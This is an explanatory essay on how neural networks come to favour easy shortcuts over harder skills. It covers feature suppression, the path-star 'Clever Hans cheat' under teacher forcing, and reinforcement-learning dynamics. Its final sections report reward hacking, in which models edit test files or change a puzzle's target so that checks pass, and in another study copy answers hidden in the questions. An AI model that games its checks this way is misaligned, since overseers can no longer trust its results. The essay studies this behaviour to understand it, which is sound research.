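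Training sometimes left a network with less readable information about the losing property than it had before training. This happened to shape in AlexNet's upper layers when colour and shape both predicted the label. Gradient starvation does not predict this loss, because a feature that gets no signal should stay roughly where it started. But properties unrelated to the label also became harder to read during training, so the loss need not come from competition between colour and shape. Training seems to have affected shape much as it affected irrelevant properties, even though shape predicted the label well.

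The loss of readability also didn't depend much on how closely the properties were related. In further experiments, one property determined the label and another matched it some of the time. The second property was usually as readable as in an untrained network, or less so. It became slightly easier to read only when the two matched in 90% of pictures.

These experiments show suppression, but they don't show whether longer training would have changed the outcome. Hermann and Lampinen kept the version of each network that did best on held-out pictures, and that version may have been saved soon after the network learned to solve the task using colour.

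### When the harder feature is also the better one

The experiment with strings of 32 binary digits is a harder test of the theory because the networks relied more on the easy clue even though it was right 80% of the time and the hard clue was right 90% of the time. The networks had five layers and trained on 256 strings. To see which clue a network relied on, Hermann and Lampinen tested it on strings in which the other clue no longer predicted the label. As the easy clue became more reliable, the networks gradually shifted towards it, and they came to rely more on it before it was as reliable as the hard clue.

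When the networks based their decisions on the hard feature because the easy one was almost useless, the easy feature could still be decoded fairly well from their inner layers.

When the networks did not use the hard clue, more powerful non-linear probes were hardly better than simple ones at recovering it. Probes could still recover single digits from the same half of the string with about 80% accuracy, even when that half was useless for the label. The networks had kept much of the information needed for the hard clue but had not combined it into the feature. Since the same kind of network did learn the hard clue when the easy one was useless, this fits the definition of blocked acquisition, at least for runs of this length.

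Gradient starvation alone does not explain it well. By the earlier formula, an easy clue that is right 80% of the time should leave 64% of the starting signal, which is plenty to learn from. The small training set may matter more. The network has about 53,000 weights, so it may be able to memorize the strings on which the easy clue fails, and those strings would then stop providing a signal.

Under the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, the amount of data could also explain the block. Using the hard clue instead of the easy one would save 0.175 nats per example, or 45 nats over 256 examples. If the hard rule takes over 45 nats more to describe than the easy rule, the easy rule gives the shorter total description, but a larger dataset could reverse that. Training the same networks on ten or a hundred times as many strings would test this. If they then learned the hard clue, that would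 show that the block came from scarce data.

### Learning both features and still representing one more strongly

In all these experiments, a model could use the easy feature instead of the hard one because both gave the same answer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed that possibility in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their networks had to report each feature through a separate output, and the two features were statistically independent, so getting the easy one right did not improve the score on the hard one.

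In the simplest version, the easy feature was the value of a single input digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end it got both right on every test example. An easy feature can therefore be learned first without blocking a harder one. Blocking requires the two to share a loss, so that learning the easy feature also reduces the error needed to learn the hard one. The experiment also shows that a hard feature can take a long time to learn even without a competing feature, so learning it late is not by itself evidence of starvation.

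Even so, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the network's last hidden layer than the hard feature did. When the researchers reduced that layer's activity to its two main directions, the examples split into two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature had almost no visible effect. The easy feature's share of the variation kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and it grew fastest while performance on the hard feature was improving most quickly.

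Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trace this dominance to two causes. One is the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when they taught the network the hard feature first. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature through many different intermediate steps, but can copy a digit in essentially one way. To account for this, they counted all activity related to any pattern of the hard feature's input digits. This made little difference when the network learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap closed, and in some cases the hard feature slightly exceeded the easy one.

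This suppression is much milder, because the network has the skill and uses it without error. It also makes some earlier evidence less clear. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had internal activity much like that of networks trained on the easy one alone. A researcher who compared only the broad pattern of activity could easily conclude that the hard feature was missing.

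### Evidence from large pretrained models

The networks described so far were mostly small, and the tasks artificial. Starvation could be weaker or stronger in a large pretrained model. It could be weaker because the model may already have the hard feature from pretraining, which makes that feature much more available. This was probably the case with the pretrained image network in the experiments of Ge and colleagues. It could be stronger because the model may start out confident in the easy feature. A small network begins training by giving the right answer a probability of about 50%, so its signal is 0.5. If a language model already gives the right answer a probability of 98% from the question alone, its signal is only 0.02 from the first step.

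Ahmed and colleagues rely on this second possibility when they argue that the text side of a model leaves its image side with too little gradient. They write that they test this claim across architectures, but the architecture comparison in their appendix measures how often models answer as if a blank or unrelated picture supported the question, before and after a new training method.

Nine of the ten base models compared place the image in the same sequence as the words. On average, the new training lowered the rate at which these nine answered questions about blank pictures from 0.665 to 0.146. The tenth, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, keeps the image outside the sequence and uses it through separate connections, and its rate fell from 0.706 to 0.122. The training method evidently works for both designs, but this is little evidence about gradient starvation, because the comparison didn't measure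 gradients. Ahmed and colleagues offer another reason why models answer questions about blank pictures: ordinary training data contain no such pictures, so models never learn to decline. That could happen even in a model whose image side received a strong signal throughout training.

A direct test would measure updates to the parts of a model that process images, separately for questions that the text alone can answer and questions that it cannot, then repeat the measurement in a matched run without the textual clue. If starvation is the cause, the updates should shrink as the model becomes confident from the text, but stay larger in the matched run. The captioned plots of Ye and colleagues provide the behavioural half of such a test in a pretrained model. But that model learned from rewards for its own sampled answers, so the formula for the logistic loss does not apply directly.

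## How next-token training can hide the hard step

In the examples so far, the shortcut was part of the input, such as a caption, a background or an easy clue. When a language model learns to write an answer several tokens long, the shortcut can come from the answer itself. The standard method, *teacher forcing*, trains a model to predict each token while showing it the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. This is efficient because a computer can process every position in a text at once. But the model is then trained on each later step of an answer with the earlier steps already done for it.

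A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate when the model writes on its own. If it gets 1% of tokens wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that such a model may still have learned a good plan that it sometimes fails to carry out. They ask whether teacher forcing produces an accurate next-token predictor in the first place. Training may fail to find such a predictor, although one always exists, because the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

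### A graph with three arms

Their test uses a *path-star graph*, in which several arms of equal length lead outward from one central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the name of the centre, and the name of a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with these three arms:

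- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The model receives the nine edges as separate pairs, in a shuffled order that begins with 9–1, 10–6 and 8–2. It then receives the centre, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so remembering that 8 once led to 7 doesn't help.

Under teacher forcing, the model makes four predictions:

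1. **Node 4.** The question names the centre, so the model can copy it.
2. **Node 8.** Three edges start at 4, and they lead to 8, 5 and 9. To choose between them, the model has to work backwards from the goal. Edge 2–7 leads back to 2, and edge 8–2 leads back to 8.
3. **Node 2.** The training procedure now supplies 8, whatever the model predicted. Only one edge starts at 8, so the model can copy the node at its other end.
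4. **Node 7.** The procedure supplies 2, and the only edge that starts at 2 ends at 7.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works equally well on the wrong arm because it doesn't depend on the goal. A model that has learned only to copy will pick an arm at random, follow it to the end, and be right one time in three.

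The loss gap is ln 3, or 1.10 nats per graph, and all of it comes from predicting node 8. That is a large gap, since the copying model gets two thirds of the paths wrong. But it is 83% accurate if we score each token separately and supply the correct earlier nodes. Longer arms would bring that figure closer to 100% without making more paths correct.

### How copying uses up the supervision

The model could have learned to search backwards by predicting the later nodes. Node 2 is one lookup away from the goal, and node 8 is two. A model that had to predict node 2 without seeing node 8 could learn the first lookup and then build on it. But once the model can copy node 2 from the edge that starts at 8, that prediction produces almost no error, and so almost no training pressure to search backwards. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the easy feature is part of the correct answer.

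The error on node 8 remains large, but it is hard to learn from because a model that can get from 7 back to 2, but not from 2 back to 8, predicts node 8 no better than one that can do neither. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare this to searching through combinations of operations. If a network has ten candidate operations for each lookup, two lookups allow 100 combinations and four allow 10,000, and a partly correct combination does not reduce the error. The search is much smaller, they note, if the network uses the same operation for every lookup, because it then has only ten possibilities to try.

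*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues formally that, once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning *parity*, which is whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is known to be hard to learn by gradient descent. If the digits are random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the answer.

### What the models learned

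Bachmann and Nagarajan tested Mamba, a recurrent network, and two transformers, the usual kind of network for language models. They trained Mamba and one transformer, the 12-layer GPT-Mini, from scratch. The other transformer was GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model with 36 layers. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on graphs with the same number and length of arms, so any failure happened without a distribution shift.

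On graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, counting the centre, GPT-Mini found the correct path 49.8% of the time, GPT-2 Large 48.9% and Mamba 48.5%. With five arms, they scored 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2%. These scores are close to the chance rates of 50% and 20%, even though the models had fitted their training graphs perfectly. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) explains that such a model memorizes the first node after the centre for each training graph, and picks a random neighbour of the centre on new graphs.

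To check that the models were copying, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, every model followed that node's arm to its end at least 95% of the time. The models' failures therefore came from choosing the wrong arm at the start, not from errors that built up along the path.

Two further experiments changed how the models trained. In *teacherless* training, a meaningless placeholder replaces the earlier nodes, so the model has nothing to copy from. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal to the centre, so each step is a single lookup. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node after the centre. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy in percent.

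| Graph | Chance | Ordinary training | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The cases where teacherless training succeeded fit the definition of blocked acquisition, because the same model learned the skill from the same kind of graphs once it could no longer copy. On the five-arm graphs, it became accurate on the later nodes first, as we would expect if it was working backwards from the goal.

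The evidence is much weaker for the other models. GPT-Mini succeeded without the earlier nodes only on the smallest graphs, and Mamba scored zero on all of them, so the shortcut may not be why they failed.

Reversed training shows that these networks can easily learn the individual lookups when each one has its own supervision. It doesn't show that they can do the whole search internally before writing anything, as the original task requires.

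In the "first node only" column, training leaves the model nothing to copy, yet it still does no better than guessing. So the cheat seems to make the later nodes useless for learning the first node, rather than interfering with that learning directly.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Most of the shortcuts discussed so far fail on some examples that a larger or more varied dataset could include. The copying rule, however, is correct for every node after the first in every path-star graph, so adding more graphs would never train the model to stop copying. More graphs would make it harder to memorize the first node, but a model that can't memorize or search will guess that node.

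In two experiments, more training data did not make ordinary next-token training succeed. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data for graphs with two arms of five nodes, and accuracy stayed at 50%. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million in all, and the ordinary method still failed on graphs of that size.

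This is hard to reconcile with the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, under which a more accurate rule eventually replaces a less accurate one if it lowers the loss at all. Searching backwards lowers the loss by 1.10 nats on every three-arm graph, and a short computer program could do it. The rule is apparently hard for the network to learn even though it is simple to describe.

The difficulty depends strongly on the length of the paths. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to predict only the first node, so these models also had nothing to copy. A small transformer trained from scratch learned most of the graphs with four nodes per path, the length in the worked example. It failed once paths had five nodes, the shortest length that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested. So a network can learn a short search even with very little supervision.

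### Making the task learnable

Frydenlund's 2024 paper investigated why knowing only the goal helps a model so little in finding the first node. It reproduced the failure in 11 runs for each setting, then changed how the model received the graph. Every run succeeded when the question came before the edges and each arm's edges stayed together in order. But Frydenlund later pointed out that a model can solve that version by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. When the edges were fully shuffled, ordinary language models still failed in every run.

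Frydenlund also proved that a transformer of this kind can represent a correct solution, so the failures come from the solutions training finds, not a limit of the architecture. One obstacle was overfitting. The training data almost never contained the same graph with two different goals, so a network could link a goal to accidental details of its graph. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals. After this change, a transformer that processes the whole graph in both directions before writing learned the three-arm task under teacher forcing in 5 of 11 runs, which was the first sign that teacher forcing doesn't always prevent the skill.

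The 2025 paper went further and trained ordinary next-token models that solved the task on small graphs. Frydenlund calls the original problem *supervision adulteration*, meaning that the training procedure supplies so much of the answer that most of the supervision ends up teaching something else. Any one of these changes could make the task learnable:

- hiding some of the earlier nodes, or replacing them with random ones
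- training on graphs with branching arms, then testing on the original kind
- choosing a goal anywhere along an arm instead of always at the end
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths

The Clever Hans cheat still works fully when the goal is moved or the lengths are mixed, so a model can learn to search without giving up copying. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes add easier versions of the search. In the worked example, if the goal is 2 instead of 7, a single backward lookup finds 8. A model can learn that lookup and then extend it to goals farther from the start.

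Lost supervision still explains the original experiments well, because each remedy gives the model something to learn from besides the full search. But the cheat alone isn't enough to stop the model from learning the skill. The failure also depended on training data in which every problem was the same length and had its goal at the end of an arm.

The remedies are fragile. When Frydenlund moved the goal in a set-up close to the original one, with a fixed dataset and the question after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. *The Belief State Transformer* had reported that the same change didn't work, but with a success rate this low, a few runs could easily all fail. Every remedy also became less successful as graphs gained more or longer arms.

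Frydenlund doubts that planning is the main difficulty. In one experiment, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm before writing its answer. This meant following each arm from end to end, without having to choose between them. Even so, only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The hard part may be piecing an arm together from shuffled edges.

### Predicting further ahead

*Multi-token prediction* trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens from the same earlier text. In the worked example, a model given only the answer's first token, 4, would have to predict both 8 and 2. Without 8 in its input, it can't copy 2 from the edge that starts at 8, and the quickest way to find 2 is to look up which node comes before the goal. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, Huang and colleagues found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, given half a million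 training examples.

To see whether the gain came only from preventing the cheat, they also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every node and copying is never enough. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction did begin to learn this task, and performance improved with more data and larger models. This supports the idea that the cheat had been using up the supervision. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it must also help in some other way.

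Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism and prove it for a simplified two-layer network on graphs with two arms of three nodes. The extra prediction gives the first layer its own learning signal, which teaches it to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to step back along the arm from the goal. Under ordinary training, the learning signals for the two layers depend on each other, and neither layer is useful until the other works.

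Multi-token prediction doesn't solve every path-star graph. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed on graphs with five arms of five nodes, even when the model predicted four tokens at once. Only the paper's own method, which trains on the order of the upcoming tokens, reached perfect accuracy. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), several methods that predict additional tokens also made models noticeably worse at predicting the next one.

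Researchers can also keep the training method and change the data. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a piece of the later path and inserted it before the first node in some training examples. For paths of five nodes, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% with two arms and from 5% to 100% with twenty. With two arms of ten nodes, models still scored about 50% if they wrote the path directly, but 91% if they first wrote a piece of the later path. On longer graphs, then, the benefit came from working out part of the route in advance.

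*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports a simpler change, which is to train the model to predict the edge list as well as the answer. The usual set-up trains it only on the answer. With this change, an ordinary next-token transformer could learn the task perfectly on some graphs, although it needed a great deal of data and still failed on others. Language-model pretraining resembles the changed set-up because it normally covers every token of a text. The usual set-up is closer to supervised fine-tuning, which often trains only on the answers.

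Some common reinforcement learning methods fail to repair a model that already relies on the cheat. *Q♯* (2025) tested several that directly change the probability of the model's answers. REINFORCE, which makes an answer more probable in proportion to its reward, and a related method called RPO both left accuracy no higher than one divided by the number of arms. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made the model collapse.

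The paper suggests that the shortcut is hard to unlearn once a model has it. A simpler possible reason is that the rewards add no new information. A model that guesses does earn rewards, but a reward for a complete path shows only that its first node was correct. Supervised training on that node already gave the same information, and it wasn't enough to teach the search. The failure doesn't extend to all reinforcement learning. The paper presents its own method, which learns to estimate how much reward each possible next token will lead to, as a fix for the shortcut.

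### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in writing that requires planning. In their example, a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to have been a double agent. An author has to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model trained on such stories can learn to predict the revelation from the betrayal that precedes it, without learning to set up the betrayal in advance. They acknowledge that this conjecture would be difficult to test and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

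The evidence from other tasks is mixed. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-Mini on three-digit addition, teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training, and writing the digits in reverse needed slightly fewer still. This suggests that ordinary training delays learning addition more than it prevents it. Huang and colleagues found that predicting seven tokens at a time raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires values for many variables at once, it raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. The training objective can therefore matter a great deal on tasks other than path-star graphs, but these are all artificial puzzles too.

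Ordinary text differs from the original task in ways that should make planning easier to learn. The meanings of words help to connect them, and a large body of text contains short, simple problems alongside long ones. Frydenlund's remedies added easier problems of this kind. Saparov and colleagues, whose work Xu and colleagues discuss, trained small transformers on graph problems of mixed depth and found that the models could search almost perfectly over at least 15 steps.

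Large language models still struggle when that help is missing. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the first node alone, could solve graphs with up to five nodes after the centre, only two more than the small transformer. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt, reached seven. Models that had learned on shorter arms could do better than chance on arms of up to eight nodes, although they learned nothing when trained directly on arms of six to eight nodes. They could therefore carry out longer searches than they could discover through direct training, as expected if weak supervision is the main obstacle.

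The path-star task is therefore good evidence that the order of an answer affects what a model learns from it, but poor evidence that next-token prediction can't produce planning. The closest match in ordinary text is probably a page that states its conclusion before its reasons. A model can learn to produce plausible reasons for whatever conclusion it has just seen, and still have to guess the conclusion. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search before answering, the models took only 20 training updates to solve graphs that required 20 steps.

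## How reinforcement learning can settle on a cheap strategy

In next-token training, every example comes with a correct answer, even if the model can't learn the hard step from it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has no answers to imitate and learns only from its own attempts, so a strategy it rarely tries produces very little training data. If the model already uses a shortcut most of the time, a harder strategy may disappear before the model has practised it enough to earn rewards with it.

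### From rewards to updates

The basic method is the *policy gradient*, which makes an attempt more probable if it earned more than the average and less probable if it earned less. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the formula for a program that picks one action from a fixed list and then receives a reward. Each action can stand for a whole strategy. The model has an adjustable number θ(a), the *logit*, for each strategy a, and it picks that strategy with probability

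π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ,

where the sum runs over all the strategies. After an attempt that earns reward R, each logit changes in proportion to

(R − b) × (I(a) − π(a)),

where I(a) is 1 for the strategy the model just used and 0 for every other one. The *baseline* b is an estimate of the average reward. Averaged over everything the model might try, the baseline cancels out, which leaves

expected push on θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

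where r(a) is the strategy's current success rate and r̄ is the average success rate of all the model's attempts. The push depends on how often the model uses a strategy and how well it works now. It doesn't depend on how well the strategy could work after practice.

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same question. As *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) sets it out, each answer i gets an *advantage*

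A(i) = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training increases the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function keeps that ratio within ε of 1, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model.

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the standard deviation also measures how much signal a question produces. If k of G answers are correct, the update points from the incorrect answers towards the correct ones, with a strength of √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, the strength is 0.5 when four answers are correct, 0.33 when seven are, and zero when all or none are.

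### A hard strategy that is worse for now

Suppose a model uses a cheap strategy on 98% of its attempts and succeeds 60% of the time with it. It uses a hard strategy on the other 2%, and succeeds 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.594, so the expected push on the hard strategy's logit is

0.02 × (0.30 − 0.594) = −0.006.

Training moves the model away from the hard strategy, even if practice would eventually have raised that strategy's success rate to 95%. If the hard strategy already succeeded 70% of the time, the mean reward would be 0.602. Training would then push the model toward the hard strategy, but only by about 0.002, because the model rarely uses it. If the model used both strategies equally often, the same ten-point lead would produce a push of 0.025, almost 13 times as large.

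GRPO has the same break-even point. In a group with one attempt that uses the harder strategy and seven that use the shortcut, the harder strategy's average advantage is zero when it succeeds 60% of the time, as often as the shortcut does. Its average advantage is −0.56 at a 30% success rate and +0.19 at 70%.

When the model uses the cheap strategy in 98% of attempts, about 85% of groups of eight (0.98^8) contain only cheap attempts, so they provide no comparison between the two strategies. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so an all-cheap group doesn't change the balance between the strategies. It can still make the model better at the cheap strategy by favouring successful attempts over failed ones. The cheap strategy gets 49 times as much of this practice as the hard one, so the success rate that the hard strategy has to beat may keep rising.

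If the shortcut comes to succeed 95% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 66% of the groups that use only the shortcut, and those groups produce no update. A hard attempt also has much less to gain. In 70% of the groups with one hard attempt, all seven shortcut attempts succeed, so the hard attempt has an advantage of zero if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails.

Unanimous groups are common in practice. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the probability that a group is unanimous as p^g + (1 − p)^g, where p is the success rate and g is the group size. With groups of eight, most are unanimous when the success rate is below 8.3% or above 91.7%. In the log of a GRPO run on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with identical rewards, whether all right or all wrong, in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps.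 The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, recommends logging the share of unanimous groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, from the first step, because learning can stop while other measurements still look fine. It suggests using rewards with more than two values or an algorithm that discards unanimous groups. Discarding them saves computation, but it wouldn't help the model learn a hard strategy that is also missing from the remaining groups.

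### Practice against disappearance

The worked example keeps the hard strategy's success rate fixed, but training also reinforces successful hard attempts, making the steps that led to success more probable the next time the model tries the strategy. Each hard attempt makes the model a little better at the strategy. But as long as the strategy does worse than the shortcut, each attempt also makes the model less likely to use it, so the model may stop trying the strategy before it overtakes the shortcut.

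Suppose the hard strategy's success rate rises evenly with practice from 30% to 60%. Suppose also that each hard attempt lowers that strategy's share of attempts by about 6% while its success rate trails by 30 points, and by proportionally less as the gap closes. The table shows how many attempts of both kinds the model makes on average before the hard strategy catches up, for different amounts of required practice.

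| Hard attempts needed to catch up | Lowest share of attempts | Total attempts | Total if the share stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45% | 7,400 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 51,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 0.005% | 1.5 million | 10,000 |

Doubling the practice a skill needs, from 100 to 200 attempts with the hard strategy, makes the wait about 29 times as long. A run with 4,000 problems, eight attempts at each and five passes through the data makes 160,000 attempts. On average, that is enough for a skill that needs 100 hard-strategy attempts and far too few for one that needs 200. The hard strategy's share never reaches zero in this model, so a long enough run would get past the block, but no ordinary run would last that long.

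The calculation assumes that the model improves at the hard strategy only by using it. If the two strategies share steps, practicing the easy one may also improve the hard one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied a task in which a model shortens strings of letters according to known rules, so that a program can check every step. Early in training, successful attempts mostly applied one rule at a time. Later they also used combined steps, such as replacing "bae" with "a" at once, where the original rules need two replacements. The model could build these combined steps from the single-rule steps that the easy strategy kept producing.

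Practising a reasoning pattern may also do little to improve it. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. They sorted the answers into reasoning patterns, for example by whether the model checked each step or only the final result. To measure how well a pattern worked, they gave a model the start of an answer that used the pattern and let the model finish.

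After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rates of the individual patterns sometimes hardly changed. When success rates hardly change, training settles on the strategy that had the highest one at the start. But the models could already carry out these patterns, and a skill they had only half learned might have improved more with practice.

Which strategy the model settles on also depends on which questions the shortcut fails. The discussion so far has assumed that it fails at random, but a real shortcut often solves some questions every time and others never. On a question the shortcut never solves, a failed attempt at the harder strategy scores no worse than the shortcut. If a hard attempt is the only one of eight to succeed, its advantage is 2.65.

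Averaged over all the questions, training discourages a hard strategy that succeeds 30% of the time as strongly as before. But a model that can tell the two kinds of question apart can learn to use the hard strategy only where the shortcut fails. *Select and Improve* (2026) found this kind of sorting in controlled experiments, where reinforcement learning trained models to use the reasoning pattern best suited to each problem.

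Grouping attempts by solution method could remove the competition between methods altogether. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) used a language model to suggest several methods for each training question, then gave each method its own group of attempts. An attempt at a hard method is compared only with other attempts at that method, so a success can be reinforced even when a shortcut works more often.

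With a further penalty that keeps any one method from taking over, their models scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher than strong existing methods, but this gain doesn't show how much the separate groups contributed. The paper's theory also goes further than its worked example, predicting that GRPO and two related methods will usually concentrate almost all attempts at a question on one strategy. The proof requires very small updates and long answers, among other conditions.

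### When the better strategy loses ground

Reinforcement learning can at first make a model use its most successful strategy less often. Suppose a model uses a shortcut on 90% of its attempts, a careless strategy on 8% and a hard strategy on 2%, and that these succeed 60%, 10% and 70% of the time, respectively. The mean reward is then 0.562. The gradient is +0.003 for the hard strategy's logit but +0.034 for the shortcut's, because the model uses the shortcut far more often and the shortcut also beats the mean. The hard strategy's share therefore falls at first. It can grow only once the model has mostly stopped using the careless strategy, and by then it may be much smaller than at the start.

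Mei and Osband (2026) call this effect self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* and point out that escape can take exponentially long. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When their starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the model was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, the model took more than 7,000 updates just to move away from a worse action.

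In theory, the model eventually stops relying on the shortcut. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain policy gradient finds the best action at any constant learning rate, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. Some faster variants lack this guarantee because they can settle on a worse action before trying the others enough.

However, the guarantee applies to success rates that stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a skill that becomes the best option only after practice. In the worked example, the shortcut is the best strategy at the start, so a method that reliably finds the best available strategy will settle on it.

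### When a hack is the cheap strategy

Reward hacking adds a strategy that earns the reward without performing the task. The model may at first use a hack as rarely as the hard strategy, but a hack often works without practice. In the worked example, a hack that the model used 2% of the time and that always worked would get a push of +0.008, so the model would use it more often from the first update.

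Hacks can also remove the training signal from an honest success. If one honest attempt solves a difficult problem and the other seven in its group fail, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65. If those seven cheat and earn the same reward, all eight advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempt that showed the intended skill. This makes hacks a plausible obstacle to learning, but a high rate of cheating doesn't show that the skill stopped improving. Showing that requires measuring the skill separately from the reward.

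Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment where a model can earn reward without solving the puzzle it is given. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number, using each one exactly once. It receives one program file containing the puzzle and another testing the solution, and it may return edited versions of both. The reward depends on whether the test passes. A second check, not used in training, records whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

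In one example, the puzzle is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, which can be done with 83 − 10 − 96 ÷ 6. A model tried three calculations, the last of which came to 175, then changed the target in the file to 175. Without the loophole, this attempt would have received no reward, and any attempt that found the solution would have scored higher than the failed ones. With the loophole, giving up and changing the target received the same reward as solving the puzzle.

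Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone, and only two learned to cheat. In both, the rate of real solutions levelled off when the cheating began. The other six had the same loophole but got better at the puzzle. A hack therefore blocks the skill only if the model tries it often enough for training to reinforce it.

A small share of cheating examples in the training data can be enough to start a model cheating. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the honest models on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating was close to zero when the reinforcement learning began. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheating later peaked at between 80% and 90% of attempts, and the rate of real solutions fell as cheating rose. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. In further tests on three smaller models,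 a larger share of cheating examples led to earlier cheating, as we would expect if the initial rate of cheating matters.

In the best control, the researchers removed the cheating answers from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the reinforcement learning the same. The model hardly ever cheated, and its rate of real solutions reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared. So the model could learn the skill, but a few examples of cheating were enough to steer it toward cheating instead.

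This doesn't show that the models that cheated had lost the ability to solve the puzzles. An answer that rewrites the test fails the second check, whether or not the model could have solved the puzzle. After training on the contaminated examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most probable answer, so it really solved at most 3.7%. A test with locked files would have shown what it could still do. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating, real solutions recovered and kept increasing during the run, so training could at least still produce the skill.

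### Answers hidden in the question

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) put the loophole in the question instead of the test. They disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as a problem number, which a model could copy while still writing a plausible derivation. Training accuracy rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems stagnated or fluctuated.

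A gap like this can have other causes, such as memorization of the training problems, so the matched run without the loophole is more informative. The table gives the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct really solved. In the runs with the loophole, a problem counted as really solved only if the model answered it correctly both with the right hint and with a wrong one.

| Task | Early in the run with the loophole | End of that run | Trained without the loophole |
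|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30.5 | 5.7 | 48.4 |
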